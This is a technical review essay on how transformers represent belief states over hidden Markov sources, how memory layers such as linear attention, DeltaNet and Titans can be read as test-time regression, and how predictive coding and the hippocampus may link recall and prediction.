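An exact belief about a source with several parts can require many numbers. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 numbers (the last follows from the rest). A predictor that tracks each part separately needs only two numbers per part, or 10 in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a source of this size, made of three Mess3 processes and two others. Every combination of the five outputs had its own token, so the vocabulary gave no sign that the source had parts.

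The networks learned the smaller, factored representation. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Networks with a residual stream of 480 numbers, large enough for the joint belief, gave similar results. The belief about each part occupied its own directions, at nearly right angles to those for the other parts.

Tracking a separate belief about each part loses no information as long as the parts are independent once the token is known. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. An unlikely output from one part then suggests that the whole token may be noise, which makes the token weaker evidence about the other parts. The beliefs become correlated, and tracking them separately makes the forecasts worse.

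With 20% random tokens, the networks' representations still stayed close to the factored size. At higher noise levels, they first shrank to about 10 dimensions and later expanded, recovering the lost accuracy. The theorems about minimal memory describe a predictor that never gives up accuracy to save space, but these networks did so for at least part of their training. A probe may therefore find a lower-dimensional approximation to the belief state.

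Real training text adds another kind of uncertainty, because it comes from many writers and each document usually has only one. Researchers call such a mixture nonergodic because the source is fixed at the start of each sequence, so no single sequence shows what the others are like. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.4, and tosses heads, heads, tails, heads. The probability of this sequence is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 with the first coin and 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.038 with the second, so the probability that it is the first coin is 0.73. The probability of another head is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, weighted by how likely each coin is, which gives 0.69.

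*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) replaces the coins with two Mess3 processes that use the same letters with different probabilities. An ideal predictor must infer both which process is active and which state it is in. Its belief covers six states and can be drawn as two triangles, each scaled by the probability of its process. As evidence accumulates, one triangle usually grows while the other shrinks towards a point.

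A linear map recovered this structure from a trained transformer with an R² of about 0.985. An untrained network gave 0.45, so a moderately successful probe would have been weak evidence. The test is stronger than the original Mess3 experiment because the beliefs vary in five dimensions while the next-token forecasts vary in only two. Ray and colleagues report that the pattern emerges most cleanly when the network's initial weights are small.

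### Belief states in language models

All of these networks were trained on the sources they later had to track. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had to infer each source from the prompt, with their weights fixed. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs failed.

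For most sources, the largest Qwen model's forecasts were only about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees just the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues stress that a rule of thumb about recent letters could achieve this accuracy without a belief state, so they changed the activations in the directions that the probes had identified. The forecasts stayed nearly as good when they inserted the appropriate belief, but became much worse when they inserted an unrelated one. The models evidently use this information, though the researchers had selected sources that the models predicted well.

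*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a case between letters from a hidden Markov model and ordinary prose. A steered "teacher" model wrote the text while a hidden variable moved among eight states. A "student" model trained on this text represented a noisy version of the ideal observer's belief. A probe for this belief had an R² about 0.08 higher on the student than on a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. The researchers attribute the difference to the student's knowledge of how one state constrains the next. Much of what the probe recovered therefore required only recognising the current state.

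Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on natural text, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Levinson then grouped features that point in related directions, looked for groups whose combined activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and found thirteen.

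Three features that respond to three different kinds of text may also form a triangle, without the model holding any mixture of probabilities. In that case, the best single feature should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. Position predicted it better for five of the 13 groups, in at least one of two sets of samples. The tabulated results show no such advantage for any of three control groups assembled from random features, although one caption mentions a control that passed.

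Three controls are too few to make this contrast convincing. If five of the 16 groups had passed by luck, there would be a 29% chance that they included no controls. Steering the model towards particular corners gave scores of 0.12 to 0.42 for the real groups and 0.15 to 0.36 for the controls. Levinson regards the results as preliminary and does not claim that Gemma tracks beliefs in these groups. The search has produced candidates, and confirming them would require natural text whose hidden variables are known.

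### Is a belief state a self-model?

Shai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that next-token training builds into a network "the meta-dynamics of belief updating over hidden states of the data-generating process". The source moves among its hidden states, and an observer's belief moves from point to point in the triangle as tokens arrive. The researchers argue that a predictor has to learn both the source's movement and the belief's. Although the beliefs are the network's own, this does not necessarily mean that the network models its own thinking.

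But the recovered belief is about the source. After an A, the probabilities of Mess3's three states are (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The researchers calculated these probabilities from the source and the tokens, so they would be the same for a recurrent network or a person working by hand. A probe that finds them shows what the network has inferred about its data. The network also follows a rule for updating its beliefs, but it can do that without representing the rule or itself, much as a calculator can add without representing its own additions.

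A belief state could contribute to a network's model of its own processing if the network used it as information about itself. Uncertainty is the most plausible case. A belief near the centre of the triangle is uncertain, and a later layer might detect this and make the network write that it is unsure. None of these experiments tested for this. An uncertain belief makes the forecast less confident even if no layer detects the uncertainty.

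The belief state is not a model of the network's own behaviour, even when the network generates text by sampling from its own forecasts. This case provides a better argument for calling it one, because there is no longer an outside source. If the network is an ideal predictor, its belief state determines the probabilities of everything it will write, so an outsider who knew the state and the update rule could forecast its behaviour as well as anyone can. But a state can determine behaviour without being a model of it, just as a pendulum's position and speed determine how it will swing although the pendulum has no model of itself. A model of the network's own behaviour would have to let it forecast its outputs in other situations too, which its belief about the current text does not do.

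The argument is harder to dismiss when the source is itself an agent. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on exchanges between two simple simulated agents that responded to each other's outputs. The transformers represented a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced one belief with one from a different exchange, the forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. If such a network wrote one agent's side, it would hold a belief about the character it was producing. But it would hold the same belief if another system wrote that side, so the belief is about the character and gives the network no privileged access to itself.

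Levinson's results are easy to misread in a similar way. The only group of features that passed the prediction test and also had a positive steering score seems to distinguish third-person from first-person text. A feature for first-person text need not refer to the model, since anyone's diary could activate it.

Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, suggests that the sources a language model distinguishes may include personas, with the prompt shifting its belief about which persona is writing. This belief could become part of a self-model if the network itself were one of the sources. The training text would have to include the network's own output, and that output would have to differ from other writing in ways that help prediction. The probability the network assigned to this source would then be its estimate of whether it had written the text it was processing.

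## Memory as a prediction problem inside sequence models

A transformer's key-value cache gains an entry with every token, so storage and computation grow with the length of the text. Many newer designs replace the cache with a fixed-size memory that the network updates after each token. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, show that many of these designs, and attention as well, can be derived from the problem of fitting a function that predicts stored values from their keys. In their theory, this function is the memory. Writing to the memory means fitting the function, and reading from it means evaluating the function.

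These memories predict values that the network has already computed from tokens it has seen, whereas belief states predict future observations.

### Writing as fitting, reading as evaluation

As in attention, the network computes a key, a value and a query from its input at each position. After *t* pairs of keys and values have arrived, the memory is the function *m<sub>t</sub>* that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, and a query *q<sub>t</sub>* retrieves the output *y<sub>t</sub>*:

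$$m_t \approx \arg\min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma_i^{(t)} \lVert v_i - m(k_i) \rVert^2, \qquad y_t = m_t(q_t)$$

A designer chooses the set of allowed functions $\mathcal{M}$, the weights γ that set how much each pair counts, and the procedure for minimising the sum. The ≈ sign appears because most layers only approximate the minimum. Wang and colleagues call the process test-time regression because the fitting happens while the network reads its input, after training has fixed its ordinary weights.

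An example with single numbers as values shows what the choices do. We store 2 under the key (1, 0), then 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, but they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. If the memory is linear, it consists of a row of two numbers, *M*, and reading it at key *k* gives *Mk*. With equal weights, the exact solution is

$$M_t = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

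For our two pairs this is (2, −0.25), which returns exactly 2 and 1. Inverting a matrix after every token is slow, however.

Linear attention leaves out the inverse, which would be harmless if all the keys had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other. Each write is then a plain addition:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The memory becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). It returns 2.6 under the first key and 2.2 under the second, because each answer includes 0.6 times the other value. The same update follows from a single step of gradient descent on all the errors together, starting from an empty memory. (Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.)

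The delta rule instead starts from the existing memory and takes a gradient step on the newest pair alone. The gradient of ½‖*v* − *Mk*‖² is (*Mk* − *v*)*k*<sup>⊤</sup>, so with step size β the update is

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

After the first pair, the memory is (2, 0). At the second key it returns 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. With a step size of 1, the delta rule writes the error, −0.2, whereas plain addition wrote the full value, 1. The memory becomes (2, 0) − 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.88, −0.16), which returns 1.88 at the first key and 1 at the second. DeltaNet, an alternative to attention, uses this rule, and neuroscientists have proposed similar error-driven learning in the hippocampus.

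The memory now returns the newest value exactly, but the older one is slightly off. The size of this error depends on the order in which the pairs are stored. If we store the same pairs in reverse order, the memory returns 2 under (1, 0) but 1.84 instead of 1 under (0.6, 0.8). A second pass through the pairs in the original order raises the value returned under (1, 0) from 1.88 to 1.957, and further passes approach the exact solution.

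A memory of fixed size can't hold an unlimited number of key-value pairs, so many designs let old ones fade. If each pair's weight shrinks by a constant factor γ at every step, the linear attention update becomes *M<sub>t</sub>* = γ*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *v<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>. Mamba-2, another alternative to attention, has an update of this kind.

### Attention as a smoother

Ordinary attention, which researchers call softmax attention to distinguish it from the linear kind, keeps every pair and fits nothing in advance. When a query arrives, it looks for the one constant *c* that best matches the stored values, giving more weight to values whose keys resemble the query:

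$$\min_c\ \tfrac12 \sum_i s(k_i, q)\,\lVert v_i - c\rVert^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{\sum_i s(k_i,q)\,v_i}{\sum_i s(k_i,q)}, \qquad s(k,q) = \exp\!\big(k^{\top}q/\sqrt{D}\big)$$

*D* is the number of entries in a key. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average on the right, which is the formula for attention. Statisticians call this a kernel smoother. Wang and colleagues point out that a true kernel smoother weights points by their distance from the query, and that the exponential above does so only if all keys and queries have the same length. The derivation is therefore exact for transformers that normalise their keys and queries, which helps keep the training of large models stable.

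In the example, attention gives the matching pair a weight of 0.57 and the other pair 0.43, so it returns 1.57 and 1.43. With a steeper similarity function, one that multiplies the dot products by 10 instead of dividing them by √2, attention would return 1.98 and 1.02. An average always lies within the range of the stored values, so attention could not return 2.6 here.

| Method | Recalled under (1, 0) | Recalled under (0.6, 0.8) |
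|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 2 | 1 |
| Linear attention | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Delta rule, step size 1 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Exact linear fit | 2 | 1 |
| Softmax attention | 1.57 | 1.43 |

Interference also limits larger memories. Wang and colleagues trained one-layer networks to recall which tokens were paired in a list. With keys of 64 numbers, linear attention recalled 64 pairs perfectly regardless of sequence length. It could not do so with 128 pairs, because at most 64 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 64 dimensions. The exact linear fit still succeeded because it corrects for the overlap between keys.

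### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a small MLP as the memory, because it can fit relationships that a matrix cannot. The weights of this MLP keep changing while the model reads. For each token, the network computes a key and a value, and the memory's loss is ‖*M*(*k<sub>t</sub>*) − *v<sub>t</sub>*‖². If *g<sub>t</sub>* is the gradient of this loss with respect to the memory's weights, the update is

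$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\, g_t, \qquad M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient *g<sub>t</sub>* "surprise", by analogy with people's better memory for events that violate their expectations. The gradient reflects how badly the memory predicted the token's value from its key, and the network computes both the key and the value after the token has arrived. This differs from the token's negative log probability, so a token that the model fully expected could still produce a large gradient.

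The momentum term η*S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> carries earlier gradients forward. It is included because the gradient may shrink soon after a striking event, even though the tokens that follow are still worth storing. The factor α controls forgetting, and a value of 1 clears the old memory. The network calculates η, θ and α from the current token, so it can, for example, drop the momentum when the subject changes.

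Momentum doesn't always make recall more accurate. If we add momentum of 0.5 to the delta rule in the example, the second write repeats half of the first, and the memory returns 2.88 and 1.6. The argument for momentum has to come from how well whole models perform.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the memory alone and in three combinations with short-range attention, using models with 760 million weights trained on 30 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of average surprise in the usual sense, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, the memory alone reached 20.0, compared with 25.2 for a transformer and 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet, which adds forgetting to the delta rule. The best combination reached 18.6, compared with 19.9 for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention.

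The differences were larger when models had to find one fact inserted among 16,000 tokens of distracting text. In one version of this test, the memory alone succeeded 80.6% of the time and the best combination 95.2%, while DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and an earlier gradient-based memory all scored 0%. None of those three baselines used attention, so it is fairer to compare them with the memory alone.

In a smaller comparison, removing either forgetting or momentum from the memory raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0, and making the memory linear raised it to 28.5. Removing the short convolution, a standard component that mixes each key, value and query with those of nearby tokens, raised it to 28.7. The convolution therefore mattered almost as much as the features that set Titans apart.

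*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt Titans at a small scale when Google had released no code. The rebuilt version did not always beat established models. It filled in hidden words correctly 5.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a similar transformer and 5.2% for Titans without its memory. In film recommendation, it scored 0.437 on a measure of how high the right film ranked, slightly below a standard model's 0.445 but well above the attention-only version's 0.342. In temperature forecasting, the memory alone had an error of 0.487, slightly lower than a specialised transformer's 0.493, though the original paper had reported 0.420 for Titans on the same dataset.

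Di Nepi and colleagues blame the shortfalls mainly on cutting the input into short chunks. Their results support the narrower claim that the memory recovers some of what chunking loses. Because their language models were so weak, the results provide little evidence for or against the advantage over transformers that the original paper reported.

### MIRAS and Nested Learning

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, generalise the approach into a framework called MIRAS. A designer makes four choices:

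- the structure of the memory, such as a vector, a matrix or an MLP
- the loss that it minimises, which the paper calls attentional bias
- a retention term, which limits how far new data can move the memory from its previous state
- the algorithm that does the minimising

Titans trains an MLP by gradient descent with momentum, using squared error as the loss and penalizing both the change in the weights and their size. Nearly all earlier designs used either squared error or a dot product as the loss.

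With squared error, the size of a write is proportional to the error, so one outlier can overwrite a lot of the memory. A new model called Yaad caps the write once the error passes a threshold. If the values are single numbers and the threshold is 1, an error of 10 changes the memory no more than an error of 1 does. Two more new models, Moneta and Memora, change the loss or the retention term in other ways. Behrouz and colleagues report that some MIRAS models outperform transformers and other recurrent models at language modelling, commonsense reasoning and recall.

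MIRAS classifies linear attention differently from test-time regression. Wang and colleagues treat it as a rough solution to the squared-error problem, whereas MIRAS assigns it a loss that falls as the dot product between the recalled and stored values grows. Both accounts lead to the same additive update. If a layer stores 2 and recalls 2.6, that is a mistake under squared error, but under the dot-product objective 2.6 is better than 2, and 10 would be better still. We cannot tell from the update which objective the layer has, so the claim that all these layers share one depends partly on how we describe them.

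*Nested Learning* (2025), by the same four Google researchers, extends the idea to the training of the network itself. Take a layer that computes *y* = *Wx* and a training loss *L*. Backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on each weight. For this layer the result is *ux*<sup>⊤</sup>, where *u* is the gradient of *L* with respect to the output *y*. A training step is then

$$W' = W - \eta\, u\, x^{\top}$$

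This is the additive write of linear attention, with *x* as the key and −η*u* as the value. The paper concludes that backpropagation is an associative memory, which links each training input to the error signal it produced.

The algebra is right, but it allows two descriptions of the same weights. In the two-pair example, the delta rule stored the values 2 and 1 and ended with the weights (1.88, −0.16). Plain addition would produce the same weights from the errors, 2 and −0.2. We can therefore describe the weights as an accurate memory of the original values or as an additive memory of the errors. The equation also holds for any linear layer that learns by gradient descent, whatever it learns, so it isn't evidence that a trained network works by looking up its past errors.

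### Whether a better fit makes a better model

If these layers work because they fit keys to values, a closer fit should improve them. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this on LaCT and ViTTT, two systems whose layers update an inner network by gradient descent, as Titans does.

Taking more gradient steps per update reduced the memory's own loss but made the models worse at their tasks. By itself this is weak evidence against the theory, because the rest of the network had trained with the original number of steps and might have adapted to it.

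Liu and colleagues then reversed the sign of every update, so that each write made the fit worse, and retrained the models from scratch. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. Performance also barely changed when they read the memory with keys instead of queries (16.18 and 79.2%), although the choice of query should matter a great deal in a system that looks things up.

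They explain these results with nearly the same algebra as *Nested Learning*, but reach the opposite conclusion about memory. If the last layer of the inner network is linear, its output after a series of updates is

$$o_t = \hat q_t \Big( S_0 + \sum_i \hat k_i^{\top} \hat v_i \Big), \qquad \hat v_i = -\eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i(k_i)}$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the inner network at step *i*, and *S*₀ is the initial state of its last layer. Hats mark keys and queries that the inner network has transformed, and values that depend on the network's errors. This is a form of linear attention, and Liu and colleagues argue that the layer mixes features without memorising anything.

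That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Linear attention can act as a memory, as it did when it recalled 64 pairs perfectly. Reversing the sign doesn't necessarily destroy that memory either. If we subtract each write instead of adding it, the additive memory in our example returns −2.6 and −2.2, and a later layer can learn to flip the sign back. The experiments are still strong evidence against explaining the models' performance by how accurately the memory fits its values.

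Di Nepi and colleagues found a similar gap between the memory's loss and the model's task. They froze the rest of their network and let only the memory learn from new text. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly declined with further training. They suggest that the frozen network's keys and values no longer suited the changing memory.

These systems use two losses. The memory's own loss determines how the memory changes as the model processes a sequence, while the next-token loss trains the rest of the network, including the matrices that produce the keys and values. A good key-value fit helps prediction only if next-token training has shaped the keys and values for that purpose.

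### Recalling a value and predicting the next token

Writing and reading are also different computations, even when both are derived from the same loss. Writing changes the function stored in memory, while reading only evaluates it. The delta rule must read the memory before writing to compute the error, but linear attention writes without reading. In softmax attention, writing only adds a key-value pair to the cache, and all the fitting happens when a query arrives. The theory therefore provides a common description of these layers but does not identify a common mechanism for observation, memory and prediction.

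Wang and colleagues turn recall into next-token prediction by storing pairs in which the previous token is the key and the current token is the value. Querying the memory with the newest token then returns whatever followed it earlier, which is what an induction head does. A short convolution can produce such pairs by mixing information from the preceding token into each key. Wang and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of why recurrent language models do so much worse without short convolutions.

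A memory that fits these pairs as well as possible can still give imperfect forecasts. For the source with two hidden states, suppose each token is stored under the one before it, with perpendicular keys for 0 and 1. Given a token, the exact fit returns the average of what has followed it. Over a long sequence, this approaches the forecasts of a predictor that keeps only the last token, which are less accurate than those from the belief state. More data would not remove the difference, because the memory already fits its pairs as well as any function of those keys can. Keys that cover several tokens would help, as would keys from a deeper layer that already represents the belief, but then much of the prediction happens in computing the key.

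*Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) combines a fitted memory with something close to a belief state. The memory contains several linear functions, because the right value for a key may depend on context. In an essay comparing Harry Styles with Harry Potter, for example, the right value for "Harry" depends on which of them the paragraph is about. When a key-value pair arrives, the functions that predicted its value best receive most of the update. If two functions are equally likely beforehand and predict 2 and 0, and the value turns out to be 2, the first receives a 0.88 share of the update and the second 0.12.

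One version of the layer carries forward, from each token to the next, a probability distribution over the functions, which approximates filtering in a hidden Markov model. Lee and colleagues report that their design narrows the gap with softmax attention and surpasses it in several settings. The distribution and the functions remain separate parts of the state. The network uses the distribution to track the context and the functions to store what it has learned in each context.

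A memory that calculates its own errors has information about its own performance, which makes it a candidate for a model of its own processing. In Titans, *S<sub>t</sub>* is a running record of recent errors, much like the one the weather program used to widen its forecast ranges when its errors grew. But Titans uses this record only to change the memory's weights, and no step in its equations uses *S<sub>t</sub>* to estimate how reliable the memory is. Like the key-value cache, the memory doesn't mark which of its stored pairs came from the model's own output.

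## Recall and prediction in the brain

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain could perceive and learn by reducing its prediction errors. Some advocates extend it to recall, and this extended theory is the main biological version of the claim that observing, remembering and predicting are one operation. *Prediction and memory* (Barron, Auksztulewicz and Friston, 2020) describes the usual form of predictive coding, in which the cortex is a hierarchy with the areas that receive sensory input near the bottom. Each level sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below. Cells there compare the prediction with the actual activity and send the difference back up, so the higher levels receive only the part of the input they failed to predict.

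The predictions come from a generative model, which represents the hidden causes of sensory input and can produce new examples of that input. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who learns the hidden cause "rainy day" from puddles, drops on the window and a pattering sound. If *Z* is the cause and *X* the input, the model consists of a prior *p*(*Z*) and a likelihood *p*(*X* | *Z*). Perception infers the probable cause from the input, *p*(*Z* | *X*), while imagining tomorrow's rain uses the model in the other direction, to generate input from the cause.

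### One quantity to minimise

Let μ<sub>ℓ</sub> be the activity at level ℓ. In the simplest case, the level above predicts it by multiplying its own activity by a connection weight *W*<sub>ℓ</sub>. If errors follow a bell curve, level ℓ contributes the following amount to the total that the brain minimises (leaving out a constant):

$$F_\ell = \tfrac12\,\Pi_\ell\,\varepsilon_\ell^2 - \tfrac12 \ln \Pi_\ell, \qquad \varepsilon_\ell = \mu_\ell - W_\ell\,\mu_{\ell+1}$$

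The precision Π<sub>ℓ</sub> is the inverse of the error's expected variance, so errors from a reliable source get more weight. Without the logarithm, the system could eliminate every penalty by setting its precisions to zero.

Suppose someone indoors estimates how hard it is raining from the noise on the window. They expect an intensity of 2, with a precision of 1. The noise has a level of 5 and a precision of 2, and the weight *w* is 1, so an intensity of *z* predicts a noise level of *z*. With the precisions fixed, the quantity to minimise is

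$$F = \tfrac12 \cdot 2\,(5 - wz)^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1\,(z - 2)^2$$

At the expected intensity of 2, *F* is 9. Perception lowers *F* by changing *z*, and the minimum is 3, at *z* = 4. The estimate moves two thirds of the way from the expectation to the evidence because the noise has two thirds of the total precision. If passing traffic cut the precision of the noise to 0.5, the estimate would be only 3. Barron and colleagues note that engineers call this procedure Kalman filtering. It corresponds to the belief update for the source with two hidden states, but applies to a hidden quantity that varies continuously.

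Learning lowers *F* further by changing the weight *w*. The noise is still 1 higher than predicted, and a gradient step of size 0.01 adds 0.01 × 2 × 1 × 4 = 0.08 to *w*, lowering *F* to 2.46. Apart from the precision factor, this update is the delta rule used in artificial memory layers.

In recall, no noise reaches the ear, so the lower level's activity can change. If a reminder of a storm sets *z* to 4, *F* is lowest when that activity is 1.08 × 4 = 4.32. The cells that normally respond to loud rain then become active without any rain. A forecast uses the same product, 4.32, but when the noise arrives, the lower level subtracts the forecast from the noise.

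The example treats the cause as a single best guess. Free energy, the quantity in Friston's more general theory, replaces the guess with a full belief *q*(*z*):

$$F = \underbrace{\sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_z q(z)\ln p(x \mid z)}_{\text{accuracy}} \;\ge\; -\ln p(x)$$

The right-hand side is the surprise of the input. The surprise of the first 1 from the two-state source was 0.60 nats. If the predictor had kept its even odds, its free energy would have been 0.86 nats. Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.818 for A, with a complexity of 0.22 and an accuracy of −0.38. The free energy is then 0.60 nats, which equals the surprise and is the lowest value any belief could give. To reduce the average surprise itself, the predictor would need a better model of the source.

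Perception, learning and recall can thus share an objective, though perception changes the estimated cause, learning changes the weights, and recall changes the activity at the lower level. Testing whether the brain works this way requires evidence about its circuits. Barron and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which cells in the visual system responded less to predicted sequences of images than to unpredicted ones. In mice, a motor area excites inhibitory cells in the auditory cortex during movement, which dampens the response to sound.

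Other experiments have found that prediction increases neural activity. Researchers usually explain this by saying that attention raised the precision of the errors. If they could invoke precision after every such result, neither an increase nor a decrease would count against the theory. One imaging study measured the effect of attention separately and found that attention reversed the dampening, which gives the explanation some independent support.

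### Remembering and imagining

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is essential for forming memories of particular events. The patient H.M. lost this ability after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reviews evidence that the hippocampus is also needed for imagination. When someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered, "whatever is beneficial".

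In 2007, Hassabis and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of imagination in amnesic patients, testing people whose damage was confined to the hippocampus. When asked to imagine lying on a beach in a tropical bay, the patients gave descriptions that were less vivid and more spatially fragmented than those of healthy people. They could imagine single objects vividly but failed to assemble a scene even when the researchers supplied its parts, so a shortage of remembered material does not explain the problem. A later study found the same deficit in seven other patients.

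Hippocampal damage does not always prevent people from imagining scenes. Patient P01 had lost half the volume of both hippocampi and was severely amnesic, but could still imagine scenes, and brain imaging showed activity in what remained of his right hippocampus while he did so. People whose hippocampal damage dates from early life can also describe imagined scenes, though Mullally and Maguire suggest that they rely on general knowledge and do not truly visualise them. P01's case shows that the ability to imagine scenes can survive when memory is largely gone, even if both normally depend on the hippocampus.

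In healthy people, recalling events and imagining new ones activate many of the same areas, including the hippocampus. This overlap is weaker evidence than the effects of damage, since one area could perform different computations for the two tasks. The overlap also occurs when the imagined scenes are not set in the future. One imaging study found that thinking about other times depended on frontal and parietal areas, not on the hippocampus. Mullally and Maguire therefore propose that the hippocampus constructs spatially coherent scenes, which both memory and forecasting use.

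A memory error called boundary extension supports their view. People tend to remember a photograph of a scene as showing more of the surroundings than it did. If the same photograph disappears for as little as 42 milliseconds and then returns, they tend to judge the second view as closer up. Mullally, Intraub and Maguire tested seven amnesic patients with hippocampal damage. The patients recognised that the two pictures were identical more often than healthy people did. They made fewer "closer-up" errors but about as many "further away" errors, so their advantage was specific to boundary extension.

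Healthy people apparently fill in what lies beyond the edges of a picture and later mistake it for something they saw. The predictor in the two-box problem made a similar mistake about its own choice. Boundary extension suggests that prediction can alter a memory within a fraction of a second. It is also evidence that prediction and memory are not identical, since the patients' weaker predictions made their memories more accurate.

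### A generative network trained by replay

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, simulate how memory and imagination could come to share a mechanism. In their model, a Hopfield network represents the hippocampus. It stores each event after a single exposure and can complete a stored pattern from a fragment. Given random noise, it reproduces stored patterns, as the resting brain replays earlier activity. A variational autoencoder, which represents mainly the neocortex, compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and reconstructs the image from them.

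Spens and Burgess stored 10,000 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes in the Hopfield network and trained the autoencoder on 10,000 replayed memories. The autoencoder could then reconstruct a scene from only part of it. It recalls by inferring latent variables from a cue and decoding them into an image, and it imagines by decoding latent variables that no particular event produced. Recall and imagination are therefore one operation in the mechanical sense that they share a decoder.

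Only part of the model has this unity. Training an autoencoder of this kind minimises free energy, but the Hopfield network stores each event immediately, without that training. The autoencoder also reconstructs scenes rather than forecasting the next one, so "prediction" here means filling in what is missing.

In an extended version of the model, prediction errors determine what the hippocampus stores. If someone meets an unfamiliar animal in a forest, the generative network can reconstruct most of the forest from what it has already learned. The hippocampus then needs to store only a summary of the forest, in the form of latent variables, along with the details of the animal. As replay improves the generative network, these details become less necessary.

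A causal state keeps only what helps to predict later input, whereas the hippocampal store in this model keeps details that existing knowledge failed to predict. Those details might be useful later, but the system can store them without evidence that they will be. Spens and Burgess argue that the arrangement saves space, although they did not simulate a hippocampus that has limited capacity or discards old memories.

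### The hippocampus as a generative model

Nalluru and colleagues, who include Helen Barron from the 2020 paper, propose more broadly that the hippocampus sits at the top of the brain's generative model, where it infers hidden causes during experience and generates examples during rest or sleep. They compare this to the wake-sleep algorithm for training neural networks. In the wake phase, the network receives data at the bottom and infers their cause. In the sleep phase, it picks a cause, generates data from it and learns to infer the cause from the data, using the cause it picked as the correct answer.

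Much of the evidence that the hippocampus represents hidden causes comes from place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. When experimenters changed the walls of a rat's enclosure from black to white, the cells kept their preferred locations but fired at different rates. After a larger change, the preferred locations can shift. Nalluru and colleagues interpret the first result as an inference that the animal is in the same place but the place looks different, and the second as an inference that the animal is somewhere new.

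"Splitter cells" bear more directly on whether memory and prediction share a state. A rat running up the stem of a T-shaped maze passes the same spots on every run, but these cells fire differently depending on its recent choices or which way it is about to turn. An ideal predictor would also need different states at the same spot, because what happens next differs. Splitter cells are some of the best evidence that the brain uses something like a belief state. They do not show that the brain holds a full probability distribution, or that the same activity drives later recall.

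Nalluru and colleagues also argue that the hippocampus helps to create new hidden causes. Rats learn that a sound precedes a shock, and then hear the sound without the shock until they stop freezing. If the second stage is introduced rapidly, they usually freeze at the sound again when they return to the place where they were shocked, as if they had attributed the two stages to separate causes. Adult rats with hippocampal damage do not start freezing again. This fits the proposal, but it could also mean that the damaged rats had trouble remembering which place was which.

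### Opposite effects on the cortex

Predictive coding poses a problem for any account that unites recall and prediction. In the rain example, both used the value 4.32, but the lower level adopted it during recall and subtracted it during prediction. According to Barron and colleagues, the hippocampus should excite patterns in the cortex when it supports recall and inhibit error signals there when it predicts.

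The proposed solution is that the two signals take different routes. In prediction, signals from the hippocampus excite inhibitory cells, which suppress the cortical cells that report errors. In recall, the signals reach a second type of inhibitory cell, which suppresses the first type. This releases the cortical cells and allows the old pattern to return. Mathematically, the first route carries the prediction *W*μ and the second adjusts the precision Π.

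Recall also requires low precision at the sensory levels and high precision at higher levels, so that incoming information does not overwrite the remembered pattern. Barron and colleagues note that most people find it easier to imagine something with their eyes closed. They suggest that the brain may treat recalled patterns as fictive prediction errors, which update the generative model even though nothing new has happened. This could remove needless detail from the model and so lower the complexity term of the free energy.

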